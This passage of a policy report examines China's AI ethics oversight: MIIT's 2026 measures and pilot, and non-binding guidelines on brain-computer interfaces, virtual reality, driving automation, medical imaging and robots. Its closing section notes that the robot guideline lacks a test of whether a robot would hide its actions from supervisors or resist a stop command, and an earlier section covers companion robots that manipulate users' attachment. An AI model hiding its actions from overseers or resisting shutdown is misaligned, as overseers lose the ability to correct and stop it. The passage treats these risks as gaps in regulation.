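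Hospitals already answered to several departments with different rules. In their commentary, Zhou and colleagues suggested that the national or provincial ethics committees take the lead in guiding oversight, so that institutions would not face repeated inspections. This would have given the National Ethics Committee more than the advisory role in Article 40. The 2026 AI Measures instead strengthened MIIT's position.

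In its explanation of the 2026 AI Measures, MIIT acknowledges that AI companies face difficulties including inadequate technical methods, incomplete standards and a shortage of governance tools. Its response is to develop standards, train specialists and offer more help to small companies. The service centres could be especially useful in helping small companies.

On 9 May 2026, MIIT announced a pilot of these arrangements in the provincial-level regions that have national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Companies and research institutions in the pilot would have to conduct ethics reviews, according to *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) by the regulatory news service MLex.

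The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November, with one or two cities from each region. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the targets in *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). They include more than five standards, a database of risk cases and at least three expert re-reviews by the provincial authorities. MIIT was to check progress every month. The cities were to submit final reports for evaluation, and those that did well might receive funding. Neither Xinhua nor SESEC mentions a role for the National Ethics Committee.

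The rules had been in force for two and a half years when the pilot began, so a target of three re-reviews is low. It suggests that MIIT expected few cases, either because few AI projects fit the list or because companies seldom reported the ones that did.

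## The AI subcommittee's guidelines, from brain implants to robots

The National Ethics Committee reaches AI researchers mainly through its ethics guidelines (伦理指引), non-binding documents that each explain what ethical conduct requires in one field. The AI Ethics Subcommittee has written at least four. Another, on AI in medical imaging, comes from the Medical Ethics Subcommittee.

| Guideline | Drafted by | Date |
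|---|---|---|
| Brain–computer interfaces | AI Ethics Subcommittee | Dated December 2023, published 2 February 2024 |
| Virtual reality | AI Ethics Subcommittee | Dated April 2025 |
| Driving automation | AI Ethics Subcommittee | Published 23 July 2025 |
| AI in medical imaging | Medical Ethics Subcommittee | Published 27 August 2026 |
| Intelligent robots | AI Ethics Subcommittee | Published 30 November 2026 |

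### How a guideline comes about

Each subcommittee drafts guidelines in its own field, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) publishes them. In February 2024, for example, MOST issued a single notice containing the AI Ethics Subcommittee's guideline on brain–computer interfaces and the Life Sciences Ethics Subcommittee's guideline on mixing human and animal cells. MOST offered both to researchers and their institutions for "reference". It released the robot guideline on the same terms almost three years later.

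The texts on brain–computer interfaces, virtual reality and medical imaging all end with a promise of regular assessment and timely revision. None of them records a public consultation or a vote by the full National Ethics Committee.

CSET's full translation, *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), describes the principles as "non-binding", but some passages repeat duties that other rules make binding. For example, anyone who tests a brain–computer interface on people must pass ethics review under the medical rules and handle the data as the Personal Information Protection Law requires. The translation's introduction attributes the principles to a Communist Party commission, which makes a subcommittee's advice seem more authoritative than it is.

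A guideline might also gain force through the 2023 Measures. Article 3 of the Ministry of Science and Technology's text requires research to comply with China's "science and technology ethics norms" (科技伦理规范) as well as its laws. It is unclear from the article whether a guideline counts as a norm, and the words "for reference" suggest that it does not. An institutional review committee can still use a guideline as its standard and reject a project that does not meet it.

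### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records brain activity, uses machine learning to work out what the person intends, and sends a command to a device such as a robotic arm. The subcommittee's guideline has six principles:

1. protect health and improve well-being;
2. respect participants and use the technology in moderation;
3. uphold justice and fairness;
4. control risks and ensure safety;
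5. disclose information;
6. support innovation under strict regulation.

The sixth principle permits clinical trials of new devices for rare, life-threatening diseases that have no other effective treatment, if patients give full informed consent.

The guideline distinguishes restorative devices, which help patients regain or replace lost functions such as movement and speech, from augmentative devices, which strengthen the senses, thinking or movement of healthy people. The category depends on the user as well as the device, so a memory aid is restorative for someone with a brain injury but augmentative for a healthy student.

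Under the subcommittee's guidelines, research should focus mainly on restoration. Work on attention, sleep or memory for non-medical purposes may go ahead "to a certain extent" if regulation is strict and the benefit clear. The subcommittee wants these limits because the long-term effects are unknown and enhancement could distort competition in schools and workplaces. Researchers should also strictly control work that could cause addiction or affect normal thinking.

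The section on enhancement covers only non-invasive devices, and the sections on implants discuss only patients. The guidelines therefore make no provision for brain implants in healthy people, although they do not explicitly forbid them.

The guidelines set stricter requirements for implants in patients than for devices worn on the head. Researchers must compare the implant with other treatments and show that it is necessary. They need reports on biocompatibility and on safety in large animals, and specialists must perform the surgery. Afterwards, the team must monitor the patient for brain damage, inflammation, skin erosion and abnormal bone growth, and deal promptly with fading signals or a failed device. If surgeons insert the device through a blood vessel, the team must also watch for clots.

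When the study ends, doctors decide whether to remove the implant based on the patient's condition. The guideline has no rule on who maintains or pays for a device that stays in, even if the patient depends on it. Invasive interfaces for neurological and mental illness also need expert re-review under the 2023 Measures, whatever the guideline's status.

### Virtual reality

The virtual reality guideline, published by the Ministry of Science and Technology, focuses on psychological harm, including weakened self-awareness, behavioural addiction and confusion between a person's real and virtual identities.

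The guideline's most specific rules protect children. Developers should set time limits graded by age, build in parental controls and regularly submit reports on the effects on children's minds and bodies. However, the guideline does not specify the limits or who should receive the reports. Developers must also display health warnings and must not hide that a service is not human.

Under the guideline, a product should reach the market only after it has passed ethics review "in accordance with relevant national regulations". Any legal barrier to sale would have to come from those regulations. The guideline also describes the interviews, document checks and technical tests that reviewers can use.

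### Driving automation

MOST released the driving guideline through the subcommittee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*. The guideline uses the standard scale from Level 0 (emergency assistance) to Level 5 (full automation). *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025) reported that it puts human life first, inside and outside the vehicle. In an unavoidable accident, the system should look for ways to minimise harm.

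Suppose a delivery rider falls in front of a car, too close for it to stop. Braking in a straight line will probably kill the rider, but swerving will send the car into a concrete barrier and may kill the person in the car. The table shows how responsibility would shift with the car's level of automation.

| Level | Who is driving | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and below | The human, with help from software | The driver |
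| 3 | Software, with a human ready to take over | The driver, after ignoring a timely request to take over; otherwise probably the developer or manufacturer |
| 4 | Software, within the conditions it was designed for | Probably the developer or manufacturer, unless the user had switched the system on outside those conditions |
| 5 | Software, in all conditions | Generally the automated system, though a human actively intervenes in special situations |

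The entries for Levels 3 and 4 are an interpretation. According to Wang Manxi's article in Science and Technology Daily, responsibility at those levels falls on the driver, the developer or the manufacturer, depending on the situation. The time of day could affect how responsibility is assigned. *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a legal preprint, cites data showing that automated cars have half as many rear-end collisions as human drivers but 5.25 times as many accidents at dawn or dusk. A developer that knew this and still approved the system for use at dusk would bear more responsibility.

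Level 5 is the most puzzling case, because software cannot pay damages or go to prison. The guideline probably means that the system is in charge of the driving. If so, a court would still have to find a person or company liable for the rider's death. The court would not have to follow the guideline in any of these cases.

Minimising harm also doesn't resolve cases where one life is at stake on each side. The preprint argues that AI must not weigh lives against each other and that humans must make the final decision. But it accepts that manufacturers have to program the car's response in advance, so engineers and regulators would make that decision without having seen the accident.

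In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, Luo and Mei want the government to impose one ethical setting on the whole industry, chosen through wide discussion. In *The Alignment of AI Ethics Governance and AI Rule of Law*, Wang Shao doubts that ethics can resolve such problems without law, and proposes some tolerance for error at the design stage and proportionate liability afterwards. A shared setting would at least spare each carmaker from choosing its own, but neither Li nor Wang Manxi reports that the guideline includes one.

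### AI in medical imaging

The Medical Ethics Subcommittee signed the imaging guideline, which the Ministry of Science and Technology put online in August 2026. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) also names that subcommittee. The guideline's references include the 2019 *Governance Principles* and the 2021 *Ethical Norms*, so the AI Governance Expert Committee's documents are still in use even if that committee no longer meets.

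AI may help read a scan, but a doctor must decide on the diagnosis and treatment. Patients have a right to know what part AI plays in their care and can refuse its use. Researchers need written consent from participants, who may withdraw it. An ethics committee can let researchers use old scans without new consent if the patients signed a consent form at the time and the data are anonymous.

Researchers should test their algorithms on different scanners, in different hospitals and on different groups of patients. They must label synthetic images and may not use them to exaggerate a model's performance or avoid ethics review. Reviewers should check whether performance declines after a model goes into use.

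Zhang Jun, head of radiology at a Shanghai hospital, said the guideline marked a move from general principles to detailed guidance (Liu, 2026, *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*). That is a fair description of its guidance on testing, but on accuracy the guideline requires only an "appropriate standard" and gives no figures. However, a single figure would hardly suit detecting both broken wrists and early cancers.

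### Intelligent robots

The AI Ethics Subcommittee drafted the robot guideline, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's release. It covers robots that can perceive their surroundings and make their own decisions. China's larger robotics companies had revenue of more than 300 billion yuan (about $45 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

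On the day the Ministry of Science and Technology published the guideline, subcommittee member Gong Ke told Science and Technology Daily why robots need their own rules. Programmers can often reverse a mistake in software, he said, but a robot's mistake may be a physical act that nobody can undo.

People must therefore be able to supervise a robot and stop it. Developers should build in a way for a human to take control of the robot and to pause, adjust or end its actions. Li Tao, a researcher at Nankai University, told the newspaper that oversight meant a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene, which implies that a stop button is not enough if the operator cannot tell when to press it.

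A robot must also carry a conspicuous mark identifying it as a robot. Developers may not hide that it is not human or deliberately make it imitate a person in a misleading way.

Robots for children, older people and people with disabilities need a separate risk assessment, and developers must guard against over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement. Developers of long-term companion robots should assess whether users will become attached or find it hard to leave, and must provide a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise these robots for longer use or stronger attachment.

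A company that trained a companion robot to maximise daily conversation time would break this last rule, even if its customers enjoyed the conversations. Training the robot to maximise customer satisfaction instead might make users just as attached without breaking the rule. The company would still have to assess attachment, so much would depend on what reviewers did with the assessment.

Highly autonomous robots that keep learning need a dedicated system of human oversight. Developers must define which decisions the robot can make alone and when a human must confirm its decisions. They should also repeat the risk assessment after a major update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting, and seek another ethics review if necessary. This guidance is harder to apply when a robot's behaviour changes gradually through learning, because no single update prompts a new assessment.

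### Concrete duties and general principles

All five guidelines cover safety, privacy and responsibility, and encourage honest communication with the public. Human control means something different in each field. In medical imaging it means that the doctor makes the final decision, and in robotics it means that people can interrupt a machine. For brain–computer interfaces, the main concern is that the device should not weaken the user's will.

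The guidelines are most useful where a reviewer can check compliance, for example by looking for an animal safety report, a label on synthetic images, or a robot's identity mark. They are weakest on fairness. The brain–computer interface guideline calls for fair access to the technology, and the virtual reality guideline calls for a narrower digital divide, but neither makes anyone responsible for providing or paying for that access.

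The guidelines also differ on responsibility. The imaging guideline holds humans ultimately responsible, and Li Tao described the robot guideline the same way, but the driving guideline generally treats the automated system as primary at Level 5. The subcommittee may have changed its view since 2025, or it may have been describing who drives the car rather than who is responsible for it.

### Criticism and evidence of use

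Most published comment on the guidelines is favourable, and much of it comes from subcommittee members or from experts interviewed by Science and Technology Daily about their release. The most relevant criticism concerns the people who would have to apply the guidelines. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, said in remarks published by Zhang (2026) in *AI与伦理* that review committees varied widely in ability and that members could not be familiar with every new field, such as brain–computer interfaces and stem cells. He wanted every committee to include specialists in the relevant field or at least hire independent advisers. He also warned against researchers complying with an approved plan only on paper.

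Members of the subcommittees partly agree. Gong said that review committees should get better at judging the changing risks of new technologies such as robots, and Wang Guoyu of the Medical Ethics Subcommittee made a similar point about imaging. The imaging guideline helps somewhat by listing what reviewers should examine, but such a list is less useful to AI companies that have no review committee.

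There is little evidence that the guidelines are used. Sun Yat-sen University posted the brain–computer interface guideline on its research website in 2024, but there is no known case of a committee rejecting a project, or a company changing a product, because of one of the guidelines. It is too early to expect such a case for the robot guideline.

### General-purpose models and loss of control

None of the five guidelines is about general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie chatbots and AI agents. The imaging guideline mentions large language models only in its definition of "hallucination", output that looks credible but is false. The *Ethical Norms* that the Ministry of Science and Technology published in 2021 apply to AI in general and require human control, but the AI Governance Expert Committee wrote them.

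Two of the AI Ethics Subcommittee's guidelines touch on loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Under the virtual reality guideline, humans must always keep reliable control, and reviewers should look for the risk of losing it. The robot guideline goes further by addressing how a robot's learning can make human oversight less effective. It requires developers to keep the robot's behaviour within limits that people can supervise and interrupt.

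These are sensible precautions against a robot that drifts from its intended behaviour. The reported requirements do not include a test of whether a robot would hide its actions from its supervisors or resist a command to stop. They also apply only to robots, so they do not cover an AI agent that runs entirely on servers.
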